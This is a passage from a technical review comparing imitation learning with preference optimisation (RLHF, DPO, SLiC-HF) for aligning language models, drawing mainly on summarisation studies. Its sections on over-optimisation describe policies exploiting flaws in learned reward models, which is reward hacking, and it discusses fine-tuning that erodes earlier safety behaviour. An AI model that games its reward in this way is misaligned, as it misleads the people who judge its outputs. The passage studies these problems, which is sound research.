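Another way to simplify IRL is to drop the separate reward model, as DPO does. Li and colleagues do this in one of their two methods, applying DPO's loss to pairs in which the demonstration is the chosen text and a sample from the current model is the rejected one. An earlier method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), is the special case in which the model generates all its samples before a round of training. Li and colleagues generate new samples more often.

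Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, adapt the idea to fewer than ten demonstrations from one person. Their method, DITTO, starts with brief SFT, then saves samples from successive versions of the model. It ranks the demonstrations above all samples, and samples from newer versions above those from older ones. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a current sample, 20% compare a demonstration with an older sample, and 10% compare samples from different versions. Ranking samples by version assumes that the model improves each time, which Shaikh and colleagues say usually happened but is not guaranteed.

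### Whether demonstrations hold more than SFT extracts

Li et al. and Zeng et al. both argue that demonstrations contain information about preferences that SFT doesn't use. But in the beach example, IRL with a separate reward for every summary ends at the summary writers' own distribution, which is where SFT would end with unlimited data. Any advantage of IRL over SFT must therefore come from a restriction on the reward, incomplete training or limited data.

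Li and colleagues illustrate the first possibility with three answers that the starting model considers equally likely, only one of which appears in the data. SFT raises that answer's probability to 100%. If rewards can range only from 0 to *R*, IRL raises it only to $e^{R/\beta}/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$, or about 79% when *R*/β = 2. The other two answers keep some probability, which is useful if they were good. But the limit on rewards causes this, and stopping SFT early would have a similar effect.

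A restriction can also help the reward generalise. If people's summaries consistently mention when a date is a first date, a simple reward may capture that rule and apply it to new posts. Two results support this more directly. Li and colleagues trained models only on the answers that people had preferred in a chat dataset. On new pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected answers higher probability, while the IRL models favoured the preferred ones. This comparison used total log-probabilities, which also depend on an answer's length. Zeng and colleagues' reward model also became better at predicting human choices between TL;DR summaries over successive rounds, although it had never trained on such choices.

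The gains in the models' output are mostly modest:

| Study and task | SFT baseline | SFT result | IRL result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, TL;DR | 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same 10,000 summaries | 24% wins over a 6.9-billion-parameter model | 33% | GPT-4o |
| Zeng and colleagues, chat data | 7-billion-parameter model before IRL | 60.03 | 62.76 | Average of six benchmarks |
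| Li and colleagues, chat data | 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the same data | 37.27 | 37.69 | Average of six benchmarks |
| Li and colleagues, chat data | 7-billion-parameter model before IRL | 59.48 | 61.03 | Average of six benchmarks |
| Shaikh and colleagues, personal writing | Model trained on the same few texts | – | 11 points more wins on average | Automatic evaluation |
| Shaikh and colleagues, emails | Model trained on the same few emails | – | 12 points more wins | 16 users |

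The summarisation result depends indirectly on human preference data. The 10,000 demonstrations came from a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF on human comparisons, which also served as the opponent. IRL may therefore have recovered preferences that people had expressed in those comparisons. The team also used every post in the dataset as a prompt, so reinforcement learning presumably gave the smaller model practice on posts that SFT never covered.

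The benchmark gains are weak evidence about preferences, since the tests cover subjects such as general knowledge and mathematics. Li and colleagues also report IRL figures from the best of several training schedules. At 7 billion parameters, scores ranged from 59.85 to 61.03 across the schedules, and two rounds of SPIN reached 61.02. Li and colleagues did not give the SPIN baseline extra SFT because earlier work had found that doing so made the model worse.

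On TL;DR, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the reward from a version of IQLearn that also used the model's samples had a rank correlation of 0.64 with ROUGE-1, compared with −0.05 for a reward derived from SFT. But training had made this reward favour the reference summaries over the model's own text, so some agreement with ROUGE is unsurprising. The correlation shows that the reward generalised to new posts, but people might still disagree with it.

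### Adding demonstrations to preference data

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, fit a single reward to both demonstrations and comparisons. Each update raises the scores of demonstrations relative to the model's samples, and of chosen texts relative to rejected ones. A coefficient balances the demonstrations against the comparisons, and setting the weight on demonstrations to zero gives ordinary RLHF.

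They illustrate the benefit with two equally good answers. A hundred demonstrations split evenly between them, but the first happens to win six of ten comparisons. RLHF with β = 1 gives the first answer a probability of 60% because it treats the ten comparisons as conclusive. Joint training pools all 110 observations and gives it 51%. In the same simplified analysis, a reward fitted to demonstrations alone reproduces the SFT policy.

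Pooling written summaries with human judgements makes sense only if people write and judge by the same standard. If many Reddit authors exaggerate and paid labellers penalise exaggeration, extra demonstrations would move the reward away from what the labellers want.

In a chat experiment with models of 160 million and 1 billion parameters, joint training eventually scored higher than RLHF. However, the reward model that scored the results had also selected the 10,000 demonstrations, which gave an advantage to any method that made more use of them.

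### Telling human from good

The reward in the training loop measures how human summaries differ from the model's, in quality and in other ways. Suppose 30% of Reddit authors' summaries are entirely in lower case, compared with 20% of the model's. The ideal reward is then higher for lower-case summaries by log(1.5/0.875), or about 0.54. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 would raise the model's share to the authors' 30%, but with β = 0.1 it would reach 98%. A new reward model would then treat lower case as a sign of machine text and push the share back down, so repeated rounds can correct the excess. They would still steer the model towards the authors' habits, whether or not readers like those habits.

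Learning the writer's style may be an advantage for DITTO, because some users want emails in their own voice. But a summary's reader usually wants the important facts, and the style of the person who wrote the reference may be irrelevant.

Wulfmeier and colleagues observed a problem with GAIL, a method that trains a classifier alongside the model. Their version gave every token a positive reward, so longer summaries could get a higher total reward. On XSum, a T5 model often wrote up to the length limit, and its ROUGE score fell. Adding the SFT loss helped prevent this.

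A reward can also fail on qualities that the demonstrations rarely involve. Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on conversations and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. After two rounds of training, its score rose from 37% to 80% on chat but fell from 62% to 49% on safety, about what guessing would achieve.

The other weakness is that this approach assumes the demonstrator did well. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers preferred the summary from a 13-billion-parameter imitation-trained model to the Reddit reference in 43% of pairs, so automatically labelling every reference as the winner would have contradicted them in those pairs. The careful summaries that Scheurer and colleagues commissioned would be a safer choice, since FeedME beat them only 22.5% of the time. Even with good demonstrators, the labels become less accurate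 as the model improves, and once the model writes better summaries than the demonstrators, most of the labels are wrong.

Shaikh and colleagues argue that their method can nevertheless surpass the demonstrator. Writing *J* for the reward minus the KL penalty, π\* for the policy that maximises it and $\hat\pi$ for the trained model, they prove that this happens if

$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[r] > \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

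But $J(\hat\pi)$ always equals $J(\pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and substituting this reduces the condition to the model's average reward exceeding the demonstrations'. The proof therefore doesn't show when that will happen. The condition also conflicts with the method's starting assumption that the demonstrator writes the best possible texts on average. A model can surpass a demonstrator who makes mistakes, but then some of the automatic rankings are wrong.

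Pairs of summaries that differ in quality but hardly at all in style, such as a draft and the same draft after a small correction, would show more clearly what an inferred reward has learned. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scored the improved version higher in about 83% of such pairs, whereas a reward that had mainly learned to recognise human phrasing would do so in closer to 50%.

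## Experiments that compare imitation with preference optimisation

A fair comparison of imitation with preference optimisation would give both methods equal amounts of equally careful human work. This was too expensive for the 2020 OpenAI study, so the large gap it found between the methods is partly due to a difference in data. Later experiments come closer, though each has different limitations.

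### The 2020 results

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons in batches. For each Reddit post, they gathered summaries from the current model, the SFT model, various baselines and the post's author, and a labeller chose between two of them. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on all the choices so far. About 44% of the comparisons compared the post author's summary with a model's, so the reward model's training data contained plenty of evidence about where the reference summaries fell short. They then used PPO to train the policy on a million of its own summaries. This stage needs posts but no reference summaries, so it could also use posts whose summaries were too short or too long for SFT.

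Labellers preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model won about 70% of the time, but its summaries were longer than the Reddit authors'. To correct for this, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicts a labeller's choice from the sources of the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths. At equal lengths, the RLHF model's win rate falls to about 65%. Length explains about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size.

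In a separate test, labellers graded summaries out of seven and gave the top mark to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, compared with 20% of the SFT model's and 23% of the reference summaries. The RLHF model also scored higher than the SFT model on accuracy and coherence, but its biggest gain was in coverage, where extra length helps. About 46% of the adjacent word pairs in its summaries also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the SFT model, so it had not become a "smart copier" like the models of 2019.

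The researchers then tried the models on CNN/DM news articles, with these results at 6.7 billion parameters:

| Training | Average length in characters | Overall score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| No fine-tuning, only examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| RLHF on Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news highlights | 300 | 5.40 |

The RLHF model had no fine-tuning on news, yet it came close to a model that had. Its lead over SFT on Reddit is 0.84 points. Length accounts for between a fifth and a half of that lead, depending on which model's relation between length and score is used to correct for it. The team suggests that the RLHF model would do even better if it wrote longer summaries. This is plausible but untested, because its summaries were almost never near 300 characters.

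The SFT model trained on Reddit scored below the model with no fine-tuning. Imitation may have taught it habits that suit forum posts but not news. However, the untuned model's prompt contained examples of good news summaries, which the SFT model didn't get. At 1.3 billion parameters, the SFT model also scored slightly higher than the untuned one (4.26 against 4.11).

### What the missing control leaves open

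The SFT models imitated whatever Reddit authors had written. The RLHF models were first trained the same way, then also learned from the choices of trained, paid and monitored labellers, so they had more data, and the extra data were of higher quality. In a matched experiment, the labellers would have spent the same amount of time writing careful demonstrations to train an SFT model.

The time spent on 64,832 comparisons would have produced about 20,000 demonstrations for such a dataset. This estimate assumes the ratio from the 2023 ILF study, where annotators took about three times as long to write an ideal summary as to choose between two.

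Those demonstrations might have closed much of the gap. Judges in the ILF study preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit authors' 72% of the time, about the win rate of the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model before the length correction. Different people judged the two comparisons, so the rates are only roughly comparable. A model trained on good demonstrations would also write worse summaries than the demonstrations themselves, as GPT-3 did when it was trained to imitate the annotators and won only 28.9% of comparisons with their summaries.

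The missing control therefore undermines the conclusion that labellers' time is better spent choosing summaries than writing them. It doesn't undermine the practical finding that a team with a large stock of mediocre summaries can get a much better summariser by adding human choices than by training a model ten times larger on the same stock. Unlike the SFT models, the RLHF models also surpassed the references.

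### The same labellers writing and choosing

A year later, several of the same researchers ran something close to the missing control. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarise books, mostly novels. A labeller needs over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so the team split the work into small tasks. A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The model then summarises groups of consecutive summaries, repeating this until one summary covers the whole book. A labeller can write or judge a summary at any of these steps in minutes.

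To compare the methods, the team had the same trained labellers write demonstrations and make comparisons. It used passages from the start of books and a 6-billion-parameter model. It trained three SFT models, on a quarter, half and all of the demonstrations. It then gave the quarter and half models one round of reinforcement learning each, using about as many comparisons as it had used demonstrations to train that model.

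RLHF with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as SFT on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than SFT on 20,000 demonstrations. By then, more demonstrations improved SFT only a little, while more comparisons still improved RLHF.

Counting labels understates the advantage of comparisons. A demonstration took 6.5 minutes, including 2.5 for reading the passage. A comparison took only 1.8, because labellers usually read a passage once and then made three comparisons. Multiplying these out gives the labelling time for each budget:

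| Number of labels | Time if all are demonstrations | Time if half are comparisons | Which gave better summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1,080 hours | about 690 hours | About equal |
| 20,000 | about 2,170 hours | about 1,380 hours | Half comparisons |

Wu and colleagues point out that a comparison carries less than one bit of information, whereas a demonstration may carry thousands. Comparisons may still have worked better because most of the information in a demonstration concerns one writer's wording, while a comparison is directly about quality. The comparisons also included the SFT model's own summaries, so they covered the mistakes it was making.

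Every RLHF model in this test began with imitation, so the result concerns how to spend the second half of a budget. It doesn't show that comparisons could replace demonstrations. The result also comes from one model size and one kind of text. To make the comparison fairer to SFT, the team sampled from the SFT models at a temperature of 0.6, which suited them best, and told labellers to judge each summary by how well it used its length.

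The results for whole books also favour RLHF, but there RLHF had much more data than SFT. Labellers read 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote summaries and rated the models' attempts. RLHF was well ahead of SFT at 175 billion parameters and less far ahead at 6 billion. In the samples for Barack Obama's memoir, for example, the best-rated SFT summary breaks off from his early politics to introduce someone called Laura who has breast cancer, then moves on to Middle East policy. The best RLHF summary stays on his presidency, though it leaves out his life before office, which takes up most of the best human summary.

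Human summaries were still far better on average. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven. Reinforcement learning was also unreliable on this task. The last 175-billion-parameter model that the team trained at all levels was noticeably worse than the one before, and the team could not find out why.

### Dividing a budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference training. They ran over 1,000 training runs on four tasks, including summarising the TL;DR posts, using newer models with under 10 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The total number of examples ranged from 100 to 20,000, and the share used for SFT was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or zero. For preference training they used DPO and, as a check, KTO, a related method that doesn't need paired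 examples. To evaluate summarisation, they had GPT-4o compare the models' summaries of 500 posts with the Reddit posters' own.

With fewer than 1,000 training examples, using them all for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked best. With larger budgets, a larger share of preference data generally gave better results. On summarisation, 5,000 examples with a quarter allocated to SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters allocated to SFT.

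The smaller budget contains 1,250 summaries and 3,750 comparisons, and the larger one contains 15,000 summaries and 5,000 comparisons. The additional 13,750 summaries and 1,250 comparisons brought no visible improvement, which suggests that these models gained almost nothing from summaries by Reddit authors beyond the first thousand or so.

Some imitation was still necessary. DPO without any SFT did little for the smaller models, and it improved the 8-billion-parameter model's summaries only with many comparisons. On mathematics, where the untuned model often gave an answer without working, spending even a tenth of the budget on SFT helped a lot. On more stylistic tasks, the benefit was more gradual.

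This study matches the number of examples, which the 2020 experiment did not, but it doesn't supply the missing control. Its SFT data are the same Reddit summaries, so extra SFT may have helped little because of the quality of those summaries. In the book experiment, which used careful demonstrations, comparisons only matched demonstrations at 10,000 labels. Good targets may keep imitation competitive for longer, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

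Its main analysis also treats a summary and a comparison as costing the same. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written example and $0.67 for a preference judgement, and they vary the price ratio only for mathematics and instruction following. If a careful summary takes three times as long as a comparison, assuming equal prices makes SFT look more cost-effective than it is.

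The methods and the judge could also have affected the result. DPO and KTO learned from comparisons of other models' summaries. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, training on the model's own ranked summaries did 10 to 12 points better than DPO trained on other models' summaries, so preference training may work better than this study shows. The instructions to GPT-4o called for concise summaries and included an example in which the winning summary is written in the poster's own voice. This could favour models that had learned that voice from Reddit.

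### SLiC-HF: the same scorer for both methods

In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) instead held the judge constant, using one learned model both to select targets for imitation and to build pairs for preference training. The judge was an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on the 2020 comparisons to pick the better of two summaries of a post, and it matched people's choices 73% of the time. The summariser, a 770-million-parameter T5, generated eight summaries of each post.

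Their preference loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

The first part of the loss pushes the preferred summary $y_w$ above the rejected one $y_l$ until a margin δ separates their log-probabilities. With δ = 1, it stops once the preferred summary is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The second part is ordinary SFT, with weight λ, on either the Reddit reference or the best of the eight samples. This second part keeps the model from drifting, much as RLHF's KL penalty does.

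| Training of the 770-million-parameter model | Words per summary | Wins over references, according to the learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Then SFT on summaries that labellers preferred | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| Then SFT on the best of its own eight | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF on the labellers' pairs | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF on pairs from its own eight | 38.0 | 86.2% |

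SFT on the best of eight and SLiC-HF on ranked samples used the same judge and the same kind of samples. SFT gained about 20 points and SLiC-HF about 41, so also using the losing summaries roughly doubled the gain. Scaling the SFT model to 11 billion parameters brought it only to 62.3%, well below the small SLiC-HF model. The 2020 comparison of a small RLHF model with a much larger SFT model had a similar result.

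The learned judge is biased towards SLiC-HF, which was trained on its choices. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers to compare four summaries of each of 100 posts. The workers chose SLiC-HF's summary as the best 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and each of the two SFT models' 5%. Choosing only the best of four makes small differences look large, and the average ratings on a five-point scale were closer together, at 3.82 for SLiC-HF, 3.32 for SFT on the best of eight, 3.17 for the references and 3.10 for plain SFT. By this measure, imitating selected samples raised the model above the references, but SLiC-HF's gain over plain SFT was about three times as large.

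SLiC-HF's summaries were also about a third longer than those of the model trained on the best of eight, but it kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length. SLiC-HF won 66% of the time against the 6-billion-parameter RLHF model from 2020, but its summaries were again longer, and the two models performed similarly after adjusting for length. Preference optimisation can therefore produce most of its benefit on these posts without reinforcement learning. The researchers estimate that SLiC-HF needs a quarter of the memory that PPO needs for model parameters during training.

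### When optimisation goes too far

In most of these experiments, the method that optimised harder for a learned score did better, but too much optimisation has the opposite effect. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation. As optimisation increased further, the predicted preference kept rising while the labellers' actual preference fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human judgement. The team gives samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the SFT model, compared with 14 and 18 for its two final models.

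The cause is the rare summaries that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose one draft in a thousand has a flaw that earns it the highest score. The highest-scoring of eight drafts then has the flaw less than 1% of the time, compared with about 6% for 64 drafts and 87% for 2,048. Reinforcement learning can make flawed drafts even more common, because it directly raises the probability of generating them.

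The researchers found flaws of this kind by constructing test summaries. They added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two thirds of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only a quarter of the time, but it did worse on another test. It scored the post's title written once higher than the title written twice in only 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

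The choice of algorithm doesn't seem to be the main problem. At the same average reward, labellers found PPO's summaries about as good as those from best-of-N selection, although PPO had moved further from the SFT model. Optimising for ROUGE fails in the same way, but sooner and after a smaller improvement.

Imitating human-written references avoids this failure because there is no learned score to exploit. Longer training brings the model closer to the references until it eventually memorises them. The model picks up the references' faults, but the objective doesn't reward new ones. Imitation becomes vulnerable when a model selects the targets, as in SFT on the best of N. A rare flaw is unlikely to dominate the targets when each is chosen from only eight candidates, or from the five refinements used in ILF, but it would with a very large N or many repeated rounds.

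The risk remains without a separate judge. When Zhao and colleagues applied their loss directly to the labellers' pairs, the summaries kept getting longer throughout training. Their 82.9% result comes from a version they picked with the learned judge. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem when they continued reinforcement learning from an earlier RLHF model. The model came to favour summaries that began with a character's name and "reflects", and after that they started every round from the latest SFT model.

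### New kinds of text and less variety

The transfer from Reddit to news suggests that preference optimisation generalises better than imitation, and broader tests support this. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF models handled inputs unlike their training data better than SFT models did, but produced less varied outputs. The comparison also included best-of-N selection.

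The better generalisation may arise because labellers' choices reflect standards such as accuracy and coverage, which apply to any document, whereas a Reddit author's summary also reflects the habits of Reddit. Lower variety matters most when the model must generate candidates for people to choose from. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites work in which replacing the KL penalty with other divergence measures made outputs more varied but somewhat less aligned.

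### The comparisons side by side

| Study | What the SFT models imitated | Judge | Were the budgets equal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit authors' summaries | Trained labellers | No, RLHF also had 64,832 comparisons | Wins over references: 61% for RLHF at 1.3 billion parameters, 43% for SFT at ten times the size |
| Wu and colleagues, passages | Trained labellers' summaries | Trained labellers | Equal number of labels, less time for RLHF | Equal at 10,000 labels, RLHF ahead at 20,000 |
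| Wu and colleagues, whole books | Trained labellers' summaries | Labellers who had read the book | No, RLHF had more data | RLHF well ahead at 175 billion parameters |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reddit authors' summaries, then the best of the model's own eight | Crowd workers, 100 posts | Same judge and number of samples for SFT on the best of eight and SLiC-HF | Average rating: 3.82 for SLiC-HF, 3.32 for SFT on the best of eight |
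| Raghavendra and colleagues | Reddit authors' summaries | GPT-4o, 500 posts | Equal number of examples | SFT best below 1,000 examples, larger shares of preference data best above |

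## Imitation as a route to preference alignment

Imitation can contribute to preference alignment in three ways. It can teach a model the form of a good answer, lead it to produce outputs that people prefer, and lead it to do what people want in situations that its training targets never covered. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. Most of the research on unfamiliar situations uses mathematics, puzzles and games instead of summaries, because a program can check the answers.

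### Learning the form of an answer

The strongest case for imitation is that it teaches a model the form its answers should take. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an open model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a card game by reinforcement learning alone. The model had to combine four numbers into an equation equal to 24. Every attempt failed because the untrained model wrote long, rambling replies, and the scoring program could not extract an answer to reward. After some SFT, the model answered in a form the program could read, and reinforcement learning could begin.

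A little SFT helped the mathematics models of Raghavendra and colleagues for a similar reason. The team read 50 answers closely and found that preference training alone had made the model show some working but had not taught it the requested layout. Using a tenth of the budget for SFT before preference training fixed the layout. DPO penalises movement away from the starting model, which makes it harder to learn a format that the starting model almost never uses. Weakening the penalty helped slightly.

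How much SFT a model needs depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, showed that some models can improve by reinforcement learning without any SFT. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and their own to their weaker starting model. Too much SFT also does harm. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a heavily fine-tuned version of their model, it kept following the rules it had imitated and never recovered its ability to follow new ones.

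### Whether people prefer what an imitator writes

The usual argument against imitation is that people can judge work they could not have written. A model that exactly imitates the people who wrote its training summaries writes only as well as they do, but a judge can recognise a summary better than any in the dataset. Picking likely outputs or choosing among several candidates can help the model do better than those writers, although choosing among candidates also requires a judge.

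The argument assumes that the judge can check the work. A judge who has read only the summary of a novel may not notice an invented event, so a careful summary by someone who has just read the novel is more trustworthy than that judge's comparison. This is one reason "Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" divides the task into passages short enough for labellers to read.

A deeper objection is that text doesn't show which of its features are mistakes. Suppose 40% of the people who summarise posts about a first date mention that it is the first. If *v* is the share of authors who want the detail included and *s* is the share of those who forget it, the summaries reveal only that

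$$v(1-s) = 0.4$$

Suppose 40% of human-written summaries mention a particular detail. It may be that 40% of the writers want it included and none forget, or that all of them want it and 60% forget. A model trained on the summaries behaves identically in both cases. It mentions the detail 40% of the time if it samples, and never if it always produces the most common content. If the writers were forgetful, all of them would have preferred a summary with the detail, which the latter model never writes. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because it can recover a reward from behaviour only by assuming something about how people err, and a wrong assumption gives a wrong reward.

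Comparisons help because the person sees both versions. An author who left out a detail will choose the summary that includes it if the omission was a mistake, but not if it was deliberate. Judges also make mistakes, and a record of their choices doesn't identify those either, but it is easy to ask a judge again or have two judges discuss a pair. Such discussion settled most disagreements among the OpenAI researchers in 2020.

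The main argument for imitation is that the model has no learned score to raise, so it is under no direct pressure to exploit a judge's errors. That protection weakens when a judge chooses the training targets, and repeated rounds can remove it. Suppose one summary in a thousand has a flaw that a learned judge mistakes for top quality, and each round of training perfectly imitates the best of eight samples. The share of flawed summaries rises from 0.1% to 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. Although every round is ordinary SFT, the result is the same over-optimisation that affects reinforcement learning. Imitation is therefore safe to the extent that its targets are independent of the judge, not because of its loss function. Human judges slow this process because they see fewer candidates and may spot a recurring flaw, but a flaw that people reliably like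 will still spread in the same way.

### Targets that state what the model cannot know

Imitation can also teach a model to make unfounded assertions, such as a person's age that the summary's writer knew but the post doesn't mention, because the loss doesn't distinguish between knowing the age and guessing it. Suppose every writer gives the age, and ten ages look equally likely from the text alone. A model that minimises the loss gives each age a probability of 0.1, so it always states an age and is wrong 90% of the time. If 30% of writers leave the age out, the model leaves it out 30% of the time and states a wrong one 63% of the time.

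Conversely, if a cautious author writes "the post suggests" about something the model could establish from the text, training teaches the model to hedge unnecessarily. The ideal target depends on what the model can establish, and the author usually can't find that out. This is a bigger problem when a model answers questions from memory. In summarisation, the author can at least restrict the target to what is in the document, which the model also has.

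A suitable reward avoids the problem in principle. If a correct statement earns 1 point, an omission 0 and a false statement −3, then stating something with a probability *p* of being right earns on average

$$p - 3(1-p)$$

The expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 75%. Guessing the age loses 2.6 points on average, so the best policy leaves it out. The model is rewarded according to how often its own statements are right, so nobody has to work out in advance which facts it can state reliably. But this works only if the judge notices false statements and the penalty for them is large enough. A reward model fitted to choices between summaries may meet neither condition. A labeller who picks the accurate summary over the false one doesn't record how much worse the false one is, and a judge who misses the error may even reward the confident guess.

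Some evidence from summarisation fits the argument. Imitating human references made Song and colleagues' model less faithful, and imitating unfiltered clinical edits made Jeong and colleagues' models add more unsupported content. In both cases the targets seem to be at fault, and filtering them helped. Neither experiment tested the more worrying version of the argument, that imitation teaches models a general habit of guessing.

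### Following instructions that have changed

An aligned summariser should cope when someone asks for something new, such as a summary for children. Chu and colleagues tested this flexibility by changing the rules between training and testing. In a card game, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rules each time. SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation.

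| Test with changed rules | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown in images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown in images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card-game figures are success rates, and the navigation figures are shares of correct steps. SFT made the model worse at the changed rules in all four tests. The gains from reinforcement learning on the card game were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. The model gained 5.99 points on the changed rules with ten rounds of checking, but only 0.48 with one.

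Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that much of SFT's failure to generalise came from models repeating the responses they were trained on when the prompt asked for different ones. They trained models to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with a prompt that asked for the numbers 1 to 4 instead. The models failed this test, but when the team kept the prompt and scored the old commands as correct, the models solved almost as many puzzles as in training.

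The reason is that the instructions were the same in every training example, so attending to them never lowered the loss. Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words that changed each time, and explained the words in the prompt. Performance on unseen commands improved greatly, with little change on the original task. A summariser trained only with the label "TL;DR:" also gets no training signal to attend to requests about length or audience, so varied instructions might help it in the same way.

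Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles, such as larger grids or a second box. For those, the models also had to imitate worked reasoning, and with both changes SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the reasoning came from a version of Qwen3-8B that the team had already trained on each task by reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct answers. The result shows that SFT can pass on a skill learned through reinforcement learning, but not whether reasoning written by people would work as well.

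The same caveat applies to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse at first, but it had learned from one correct solution per problem, while reinforcement learning had generated eight attempts. Giving SFT as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts closed the rest, perhaps because many of them contained sound intermediate steps. SFT on the best dataset of this size did better than reinforcement learning, and 90% of that dataset came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced.

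Larger datasets also contained more of the rare methods for solving a problem, and Hou and colleagues think this is why the larger datasets helped. The same explanation seems plausible for summaries, since a single reference summary shows only one of many acceptable versions.

Some of what looks like weaker reasoning in this comparison may be a badly learned answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, a model trained on solutions by the larger Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the model probably failed to give answers the scoring program could read. The best SFT model in the smaller experiment scored 21.3% on this test, compared with 45.7% for reinforcement learning. That difference accounts for about two points of the gap between their averages.

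Work on models that process images suggests the same. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to make SFT generalize as well as RL by filtering the SFT training data, without changing the training method.

### What a model loses while it learns

Training a model on one task can damage its other abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This matters for alignment because the model may lose safe behaviour it learned in earlier training. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on summaries presumably wants it to keep refusing dangerous requests.

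Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with many different settings. At equal performance on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept far more of their old abilities than models trained by SFT. The best predictor of the loss was how far the model had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ on the new task's prompts:

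$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends towards the one nearest the starting model. Suppose a model writes two acceptable summaries of the beach post, A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, and an unacceptable one with probability 0.3. Removing the unacceptable summary and keeping the other two in proportion gives A a probability of 0.86 and B 0.14. That policy's KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.7), or 0.36, the smallest possible for a policy that writes only acceptable summaries. If the human reference is B, SFT ends with a policy that always writes B, and its KL divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. The two policies are equally acceptable to readers, but the second requires a much larger change to the model.

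(The distances in this example, like those in the proof by Shenfeld and colleagues, run from the new policy to the old one, while the predictor runs the other way. In a small test with images of digits, both directions predicted forgetting well, explaining 93% and 96% of the variation. For language models, the predictor explained 71%.)

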